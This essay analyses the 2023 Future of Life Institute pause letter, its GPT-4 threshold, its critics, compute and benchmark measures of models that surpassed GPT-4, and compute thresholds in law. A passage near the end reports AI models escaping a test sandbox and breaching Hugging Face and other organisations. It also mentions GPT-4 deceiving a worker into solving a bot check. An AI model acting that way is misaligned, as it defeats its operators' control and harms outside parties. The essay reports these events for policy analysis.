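Meta has since become more selective. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, and gave safety as a reason. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without making its weights available for download. Bender noted that only selected users could get access through an API, and saw this as a reversal of the 2024 essay. A company can also keep a model closed to make money from it, so the decision doesn't show that Meta thought Muse Spark was dangerous. Meta did not give up open release. The Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that the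 company had launched an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having called for a ban on open weights and described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good, according to The Decoder. He considered powerful open models riskier than closed ones because they lack safeguards and nobody can recall them. He was most worried about biology, arguing that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas building defences would take years even in the best case.

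Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for every powerful model, open or closed, from any country. Critics accused Anthropic of criticizing open models to protect its business from cheaper competition. Anthropic does have that interest, just as Meta had an interest in openness when LeCun predicted that the open platform would win. But mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic's models too, so the accusation is weaker against this proposal than it would be against a ban on open weights.

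## What the 2023 pause letter asked for and what threshold it implied

The people who protested outside Meta's office in September 2023 worried partly about models that Meta had not yet built. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter entirely about models that had not yet been built. The letter followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It is dated 22 March but became public about a week later, and DAIR (2023), a research institute that criticised it, gives the date as 28 March.

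The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ of 31 March that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign and research groups. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign, and the institute acknowledged that not all of them agreed with every part. The wording is therefore good evidence of what the institute wanted, but weaker evidence of what any particular signatory believed.

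Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false signatures. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, these included Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began checking each name, and by 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Emad Mostaque, who had released Stable Diffusion's weights seven months before the letter, and Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019.

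### The demand, the work and the exemptions

The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but it did not say which governments, under what law or for how long.

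During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them. Any system that met the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Courts use that standard for criminal convictions, and it is extremely demanding for a new technology. In a footnote, the institute cited as precedent an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", a much weaker standard. Most people would say a modern car meets the weaker standard, but nobody could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that driving one is safe.

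The institute also wanted developers to redirect their research towards making existing systems more accurate, more secure and easier to understand. It asked them to help policymakers set up new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, label synthetic media, establish liability for harm and pay for safety research. Little of this depends on GPT-4 or on a pause, so a reader could support most of it and still oppose the pause.

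The institute exempted AI research in general and systems already on the market from the proposed pause, and it estimated that its demand would affect only "a very small pool of actors".

The letter was less clear about how the pause would end. The phrase "at least" allowed for an extension, but the letter didn't require the safety rules to be finished before training resumed. In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute admitted that the work it had listed would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so either the pause would have had to last longer or training would have resumed before the work was done. The institute answered that a pause could "help channel the political will", a more modest aim than making the next models safe.

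### Claims about 2023 and questions about the future

Four of the institute's claims concern the world as it was in March 2023, so people could check them at the time:

- Laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build stronger systems.
- Nobody was planning for or managing this with enough care.
- Nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control the systems.
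- AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

The letter's claim about control was largely correct, at least in a modest sense. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who strongly opposed the letter, noted in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, that users had got just about every chatbot to leak confidential details. A developer that cannot prevent such leaks does not reliably control its product. But a chatbot that leaks information is still very far from a system that resists being switched off.

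The claim about human-competitive AI was harder to assess. The institute cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. Both companies stood to gain if people thought GPT-4 was impressive. OpenAI's evidence included GPT-4's passing score on a simulated bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that tests designed for people reveal little about how useful a model is in real work. That is a fair objection to the evidence, but the institute's claim that AI was "becoming" competitive is too vague to refute.

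The institute put its worst fears as questions, asking whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and "untruth", automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. The first question mainly concerns misuse, though a model can also produce untruth without anyone intending it. The second concerns economic disruption. The last two concern loss of control, and either outcome could be an existential catastrophe.

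These questions imply that all four outcomes are possible, but the institute gave no probability or date for any of them, so nobody can score them as forecasts.

The institute's FAQ gives three concrete examples, but they are weak support for a pause because they involved existing systems, which the pause would not have affected. The examples are a drug-discovery model that researchers had used to design chemical weapons, a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving an online check meant to keep out bots, and a man who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

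### From "more powerful" to "larger"

In the letter, the institute referred to systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days after the letter's date, it described the same demand in the FAQ as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Its newsletter of that day, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023), referred only to "large models". For measurement, the institute proposed a third quantity in the FAQ, training compute, and said that a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but it did not suggest a number.

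Power, size and compute can give different answers. The usual rule of thumb for training compute shows this for two invented models:

| | Parameters | Units of training text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 billion | 3 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Model B | 200 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Model B is twice as large as Model A but takes only two thirds of the compute to train. Model A may well be more capable, because it was trained on three times as much text. If GPT-4 had been a model like A, a ban on models larger than GPT-4 would have stopped B, but a ban on using more compute than GPT-4 would have allowed it.

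The choice of measure also determines whether OpenAI could have improved GPT-4 with further training, since that would have made the model more powerful but not larger. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that new abilities no longer came mainly from increases in size, and that developers were gaining more by connecting models to other software. Sam Altman expressed a similar view that April, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023). Compute was still a sensible measure for a rule that had to work quickly, because an inspector can count processors before anyone knows what a model will be able to do.

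Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, complained that the letter did not make clear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Altman similarly said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Both were right, but no outsider could have turned the letter's threshold into a number, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, details that Altman could have supplied.

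Fox News reported that he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust but thought it was the wrong way to address the issue. On 30 May he signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) remarked that this statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. The statement also didn't call for anyone to stop anything, which made it much easier for the head of an AI company to sign.

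### Three readings of the GPT-4 line

The letter can be read in at least three ways, and refuting each would take different evidence. People who say events have refuted it usually assume one of these readings, that the institute regarded anything beyond GPT-4 as dangerous.

| Reading | Words that support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger line:** systems beyond GPT-4 are unsafe | "profound risks to society and humanity"; the comparison with human cloning and eugenics | Much stronger models in wide use for years, with good monitoring and no severe harm |
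| **Procedural line:** nobody should go further until oversight has caught up | Planning and management "is not happening"; "stepping back from the dangerous race" | Proof that oversight was already adequate in 2023, or that a pause would not have improved it |
| **Focal point:** an obvious place for rivals to stop together | "public and verifiable"; "all key actors" | Proof that laboratories would have refused even if all their rivals had agreed, or that the line was too unfair for all of them to accept |

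The idea that the threshold marked a danger line has some support in the institute's principle that powerful systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", which puts the burden of proof on developers. The institute's examples of technologies that society had paused also support this reading, since they included human cloning and eugenics, and nobody expected those pauses to end after six months.

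But the institute had also said that nobody could reliably control the systems that already existed, and it exempted those from the pause. If the danger was the lack of control, it began before GPT-4. The institute also never said that a slightly stronger model would cause a disaster. A fixed delay would be an odd response to such a model, because the model would be as dangerous in October as in March unless somebody had learned to make it safe.

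The procedural reading fits more of the text. The institute quoted an OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." They disagreed about when outside review should begin, and the dispute involved GPT-4 only because it was the strongest system at the time. In the FAQ, the institute compared the pause to the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists had stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed which to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. Research then continued under those rules.

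On this reading, a harmless successor to GPT-4 does not show that the institute was wrong. An inspector who stops work on a building because nobody has checked the plans isn't proved wrong if the building stays up. A long run of harmless models would still weaken the case for a pause. The institute's admission about the timetable is a more direct problem, because six months would not have been enough for oversight to catch up.

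GPT-4 was famous and new, so "no further than GPT-4" was easier to agree on than a limit stated in FLOP. It was what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a choice that people settle on because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories themselves would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. If so, each company might have stopped willingly once it was sure that the others had. The institute's only evidence for this belief was public remarks by laboratory leaders about risk and regulation. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) first reported the letter.

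To serve as a focal point, the threshold also had to seem fair. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, an essay of 30 March, objected that it mainly targeted OpenAI. Competitors could keep improving their systems until they reached GPT-4's level, and several signatories worked for such companies. On the related worry that other countries would catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short. That may have been true of countries with no comparable laboratory, but it was less convincing for a large company that was already close to GPT-4's level.

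The complaint looks weaker given what Altman said that spring. In April he said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, and on 16 May he told the US Senate it had no plans to begin training GPT-5 within six months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), Google expected to have Gemini, its most powerful system so far, later that year. A pause might therefore have delayed Google more than OpenAI. But Altman's statements could not replace a pause, because outsiders could not verify them and they did not bind anyone else.

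Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, said in June that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause and had wanted to state his view "for the record" (Fortune, 2023). But Musk did not help write the letter, so his remark is weak evidence of what the institute intended.

The procedural reading is the best overall, though the idea of a focal point helps explain why the institute chose GPT-4 as the stopping point. The institute was partly responsible for the danger-line reading, because its letter combined a limited request about training with questions about the end of human control. The fact that later models surpassed GPT-4 without a catastrophe therefore counts more against the danger-line reading, which many readers took from the letter, than against the request itself.

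### Whether the institute chose the right harms

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that misinformation, safety and effects on work were three of the main risks of AI. They argued that the institute had chosen a speculative version of each and ignored one that was already hurting people.

| Risk | What the institute emphasised | What Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Floods of propaganda | People trusting careless or false output |
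| Work | Automation of all jobs | Unpaid use of artists' work; badly paid workers who filter toxic text |
| Safety | Nonhuman minds that replace us | Hacked assistants that leak data or shut down systems |

On misinformation, they pointed out that spreading propaganda is harder than writing it. Their example of careless use was CNET, a technology site that used an automated tool to draft 77 articles on personal finance and later found errors in 41 of them. On safety, they stressed that the weaknesses they described already existed in current models and did not depend on further gains in ability.

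Narayanan and Kapoor were also sceptical of the remedy. A pause on new training does nothing about products people already use, and AI Snake Oil called an attempt to contain language models a "non-starter". A compressed version of Meta's Llama took up 4 gigabytes, ran on a 2020 laptop and was roughly as capable as GPT-3. They preferred regulating each application through product safety and consumer protection, since a medical assistant and a search engine can fail in very different ways.

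Their argument against containment is strong for models like Llama, whose weights were already on thousands of computers, but weaker against the pause, which concerned only the largest training runs. Very few organisations could afford such runs in 2023, which required huge numbers of specialised processors that are hard to hide. Still, a pause on the largest runs could only have delayed the cheaper copies that usually follow, and the institute did not explain what would happen to those copies.

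Another objection came from people whose work the letter had cited. The letter's first footnote, attached to the claim that human-competitive AI poses profound risks, begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The paper describes harms of large language models, including the danger that people mistake fluent text for the work of a mind. In a joint statement that DAIR published on 31 March, the four accused the institute of encouraging this mistake by writing about "powerful digital minds". They said such language also shifts responsibility from the companies that build a system to the system itself.

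They agreed with the institute that synthetic media should be labelled and that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. But they wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holds them responsible for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and migrants subject to automated border controls.

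They went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because the labelling they supported is meant to address a harm on their own list, the spread of synthetic media. They were right that the institute did not mention the exploitation of workers or the use of people's data without payment. The Future of Life Institute replied in the FAQ that it was also deeply concerned about present harms, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". This answers the suggestion that the institute did not care. It does not answer the more practical complaint that a dramatic warning takes attention away from ordinary regulation, and neither side measured whether that happened.

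Some critics also pointed to the institute's funding. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Musk had helped found OpenAI and left on poor terms, so he had his own reasons to want the company to slow down. His interest does not make the institute's claims false, and most signatories did not share it.

### Whether the institute asked for too little

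Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the problem. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium was better than none. His concern was AI smarter than people, which he expected would kill everyone on Earth if built under anything like current conditions.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that doesn't care about them will use the world's resources, including the ones people need to live, for its own purposes. If it is much more intelligent than people, he argued, it will win any conflict with them. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he thought nobody would survive this failure to try again. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI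 safe could easily take half as long.

He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every specialised processor sold and limit the compute anyone could use for training. They would also have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, which he denied two days later. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

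Yudkowsky wanted the compute limit to fall over the years as training methods improved, which corrects a weakness in the institute's use of compute. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer that stayed within a fixed limit could train a model that would have needed eight times that limit at the start. This hardly matters for a six-month pause, but it would have mattered a great deal if governments had made the GPT-4 threshold a permanent rule.

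Yudkowsky and the institute agreed that six months would not be enough to solve the problem. The institute thought a short pause could start cooperation that would continue afterwards, while Yudkowsky thought asking for so little would mislead the public about how bad the situation was. Who was right depends mainly on whether superhuman AI would kill everyone by default, a claim Yudkowsky supported with reasoning and analogies rather than tests.

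Yudkowsky's article describes a danger threshold much more clearly than the letter does, but he did not place it at GPT-4 either. He wrote that the critical thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing, which makes his warning almost impossible to check in advance. Critics can reasonably object to that, but they shouldn't attribute his prediction of extinction to the people who signed the institute's letter.

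## When models passed GPT-4 and what happened then

The Future of Life Institute asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4. Developers passed GPT-4 between late 2023 and early 2025, depending on what "powerful" means. The institute's FAQ used the word "size", but outsiders can't tell when a model first exceeded GPT-4 in size because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count. Three other measures give usable dates.

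| Measure | GPT-4 | First model above it | First substantial lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (2.2 × 10²⁵) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 (5.0 × 10²⁵) |
| Average ability on benchmarks | 125.8 points | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.9) | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) |
| Length of task completed half the time | 3.5 minutes | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (3.6 minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 at the latest (60 minutes) |

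### By training compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated GPT-4's training compute from the hardware OpenAI is thought to have used and the length of the training run, and it rates the estimate as low-precision. Its figure for the updated GPT-4 Turbo is only 5% higher, a difference far too small to be meaningful at that precision. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was therefore probably the first model to use much more compute than GPT-4. Google announced it in December 2023 and released it to the public two months later.

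Both of those estimates are rough, because neither company published the details. Meta did publish them for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion units of text, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch put at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a later table, Epoch AI reduced this to 3.5 × 10²⁶. On either figure Grok-3 took roughly 17 to 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, a gap too large to blame on estimation error.

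Some of Epoch's other revisions were much bigger. It first estimated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later at 3.8 × 10²⁶, about six times as much. Epoch had inferred the first figure from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Its *Data on AI Models* describes this as over 30 models "at the scale of GPT-4". That is a fair description of scale, but 10²⁵ FLOP is only about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. Of the 33 models, only 14 have an estimate above GPT-4's, and eight have no numerical estimate. The count therefore overstates the number of models that crossed the institute's threshold.

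### By ability

Epoch also combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scores 125.8. Epoch found that no model passed GPT-4 for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scores 126.9. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, although Anthropic announced it on 4 March.

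A lead of one point is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's range is 121.4 to 133.4 for GPT-4 and 124.5 to 131.9 for Claude 3 Opus. In another edition of the index, the two models are 0.3 points apart. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, is the first model whose whole range is above GPT-4's in both editions. That is a strict test, and some model probably surpassed GPT-4 earlier that year.

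The o1 models were among the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Between GPT-4 and June 2026, seventeen models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks. In September 2026 Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. Its lead over GPT-4 is about 40 times as large as Claude 3 Opus's was.

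METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, uses a more concrete measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR (2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes, with a range from 1.6 to 6.9. GPT-5's was 214 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached 320. METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026, so the later figures are approximate. The January update also covers few models from 2024, so it can't show precisely when models passed GPT-4.

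In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is about 270 times GPT-4's horizon, and even the bottom of the range for Mythos is about 74 times the top of the range for GPT-4.

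METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable because the test contains too few long tasks. In January METR had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and it had estimated rather than measured the human time for 26 of them. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can run unattended. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. METR compares a long task to what a new employee could do in that time, since someone who already knows the project would be faster. A horizon of 16 hours therefore shows that Mythos could do things far beyond GPT-4, but it doesn't mean that a model can replace a programmer for two days.

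### More ability from less compute

In 2023 the institute called training compute "a good proxy" for how powerful a model is. Within two years of GPT-4's release, however, developers were training models that outperformed it using a small fraction of its compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 125.8 |
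| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 129.0 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 0.04 | 131.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.16 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.17 | 139.7 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 17 | 139.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.46 | 149.7 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 with about a hundredth of the compute that xAI used for Grok-3, and the two models scored about the same. Microsoft's Phi-4 passed GPT-4 with less than a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Phi-4's total is that low partly because its training data included text written by other models, and the total excludes the compute used for those models.

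The comparison depends on which models one picks. Claude 3 Opus also seems to have beaten GPT-4 with less compute, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch inferred that figure from benchmark scores, so it isn't independent evidence of how compute relates to scores. Epoch is confident of the compute figures for Llama 3.1, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and those models are enough to make the point.

If governments had turned the institute's request for a six-month pause into a permanent ban on training runs larger than GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 would have been illegal. DeepSeek could still have released all three of its models in the table, including one about as capable as GPT-5.

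### What happened inside the six months

A six-month pause that began on the date of the letter would have ended on 22 September 2023. Developers released dozens of models in that time. The best known were Google's PaLM 2 in May, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 in July, and Falcon 180B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, in September. All four score below GPT-4's 126.2 in the same edition of Epoch AI's index, with PaLM 2 at 114.7, Claude 2 at 119.5, Llama 2 at 113.6 and Falcon 180B at 111.7. PaLM 2's score is the least certain, with a range that reaches 127.1. OpenAI's June update of GPT-4 also scored lower than the original, at 121.9.

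As far as anyone can tell, the pause would not have stopped any of these releases even if every laboratory had obeyed it. But the institute had asked laboratories to stop training, and much of the training in those months was not public.

Google said in May that it was training Gemini. It has not published Gemini Ultra's training dates, but it announced the finished model less than eleven weeks after 22 September, so some of the training very probably took place during the six months. Anthropic may also have been training Claude 3 Opus by then.

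If Sam Altman's statements in April and May were true, OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so it was doing roughly what the institute wanted with its next big model, although it declined to promise this. But it was presumably working on GPT-4 Turbo, which it announced on 6 November. Whether that work would have broken a pause depends on how one reads "more powerful", since Epoch scores GPT-4 Turbo almost exactly the same as GPT-4.

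A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, complained that the companies had not paused. "If anything they have sped up," he wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024), pointing to their investment in computing infrastructure. He was right about the spending, but people who followed only the products could have thought the companies had slowed down, because the public waited almost a year for a model that beat GPT-4. A universal pause would probably have delayed Gemini Ultra by up to six months, and perhaps Claude 3 Opus too. It's hard to name another well-known model it would have delayed for long.

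### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union and the United States soon wrote compute thresholds into their rules, but neither chose GPT-4's level. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

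GPT-4's estimated compute is about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Developers who crossed either threshold had to test or report, whereas the institute had wanted them to stop at its own.

Epoch estimates that Grok-3 was the first publicly known model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. xAI released it four weeks after Trump revoked the order. xAI may have had to report the training run earlier, because the order also covered training in progress, but no model released while the order was in force is known to have passed the threshold. California used the same threshold in a state law in September 2025.

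The European threshold covered far more models, including some weak ones. The French company Mistral's first Large model took an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 120.9, below GPT-4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost 29 points more but falls just under the threshold, if Epoch's estimate is right. The European Commission can reduce this problem by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but officials have to notice the model first.

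Epoch concluded that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the number manageable but exempt more of the efficient models, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky had wanted the limit to fall. No single threshold can solve both problems, so a compute threshold works best as a quick way to decide which models to examine first.

### The letter's four fears, to late 2026

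The letter's questions about the future raised four fears, which can now be compared with events. In his anniversary article, Aguirre added others, including that AI could help terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons. Judging the letter by fears added a year later would be unfair to both sides.

**Propaganda and untruth** increased, but only some of it came from models beyond GPT-4. Much of the faked material described earlier came from image, voice and video generators, which the letter did not cover. The Russian network that wrote articles for fake news sites used modified Llama 3 models, and both original Llama 3 models score below GPT-4 on Epoch's index. A pause at GPT-4's level would not have prevented abuse of models like these.

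**The automation of all jobs** has not happened. Demand fell for some kinds of work, such as freelance illustration, but image generators caused that. Milder effects on employment don't confirm the fear that all jobs would be automated, although they may matter a great deal to the people affected.

**Replacement by nonhuman minds** has not happened either. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reported that Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", which usually means the point where technology passes beyond human intelligence and control. This is the opinion of someone who sells the technology, and he continued to make plans to manage AI, which would be pointless if people had already lost control of it.

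Humanity has not **lost control of civilisation**, but two kinds of event since late 2025 make it harder to call the whole period uneventful.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. This was misuse, since people chose the targets and used the model for their own purpose. The account comes from the company that makes Claude, and outsiders could check little of it.

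The incidents of 2026 were closer to what the institute meant by loss of control. In July OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, connected to the internet and broken into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI paused testing while it improved the isolation of its test systems. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

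The models acted against their operators' intentions, but the companies found out what had happened and contained it, so this was not a full loss of control. The intrusions also fell far short of a threat to civilisation. Still, by 2026 companies were reporting the kind of behaviour in their own products that many critics had regarded as science fiction in 2023.

GPT-4 almost certainly could not have done any of this. Breaking into a well-run company takes a long series of steps, and GPT-4 failed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. OpenAI says that by September 2026 it had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its safety policy. So the serious incidents came from models far more capable than GPT-4. The months around the time models first passed GPT-4 were uneventful. The espionage report came about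 20 months after Claude 3 Opus took the lead, and the Hugging Face intrusion about 29 months after.

### The verdict on each reading

If the institute meant that **any model stronger than GPT-4 is dangerous**, it was wrong. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were all somewhat better than GPT-4, and millions of people used such models for a year or more. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B and remove its safeguards. Monitoring would have missed many small frauds, but not harm on the scale of the "profound risks to society and humanity" that the letter described. The incidents of 2026 involved far stronger systems, so they support only the vaguer claim that some level of ability above GPT-4's would bring serious danger, and drawing the line at GPT-4 didn't indicate where that level was.

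The best reading of the text is that nobody should go further until oversight had caught up. Developers went further anyway, and events have mostly supported the institute's worry. In 2026 OpenAI had to stop testing because it could not keep its models inside a test environment, a basic form of control. The Straits Times also reported that the US government had invoked national security earlier that year to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed its orders. These case-by-case blocks and their reversal suggest that, three years after the letter, officials still had no settled procedure for deciding which models were safe to release.

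The institute seems to have been right about the problem, but a pause in 2023 would not necessarily have fixed it. The public went nearly a year without a model clearly stronger than GPT-4, almost twice as long as the requested pause, though training continued. Governments used some of that time but made little more than a start on oversight. Biden issued his order, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit. Aguirre counted both as progress, but in March 2024 he still called the most powerful systems "largely ungoverned." Engineers in 2023 also could not have tested whether their methods would contain the models of 2026.

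The last possibility is that GPT-4 was **a convenient place for rivals to stop together**. Nobody tried it, so there is no direct evidence that it would have failed. It might have worked briefly if Google had been willing to interrupt its work on Gemini. It could not have lasted, because the laboratories would soon have disagreed about which models were more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI kept secret the figures needed to settle the question.

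The institute's belief that laboratories would welcome a joint slowdown looks more plausible now than it did then. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's head of research, petitioned the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Altman did not sign, but he said on the same day that the industry might have to slow down, in a way that didn't look like collusion. These statements came three years after the letter and followed a frightening incident, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would have accepted in March 2023. The petitioners also asked for tools that did not yet exist, which suggests that in 2023 the laboratories would have had no reliable way to check that their rivals had stopped.

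## How the letter's authors and signatories have explained it since

The six months that the Future of Life Institute had asked for ended on 22 September 2023, and no laboratory had announced a pause in response. That week Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the effort as the institute's president, said he had never expected one. According to The Guardian (2023), he thought many company leaders privately wanted to pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom", so "no company can pause alone."

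Tegmark told the news site Semafor that his "key goal" was to make it acceptable to ask whether AI development should slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He said many people had been anxious about AI but feared being called Luddites. He thought the letter had achieved that goal, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the coming British summit on AI safety.

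AI risk did become a more respectable subject in those months, but nobody can say how much of this was due to the letter. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already drawn attention to AI, and the extinction statement followed in May. The Future of Life Institute claimed in its press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That is too strong, because people had been arguing publicly about the risks of language models since GPT-2.

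Tegmark still wanted a pause. He told the Guardian that models "more powerful than what we have now" had to wait until they could meet agreed safety standards. GPT-4 was still the strongest public model, so the threshold was the same as the letter's. But the letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, and he now wanted it to last until developers met the standards. As a model for these, he suggested the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. A regulator can bind every competitor in a country at once, which would solve the problem that no company would pause alone. It would also need a test to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, which Tegmark did not propose.

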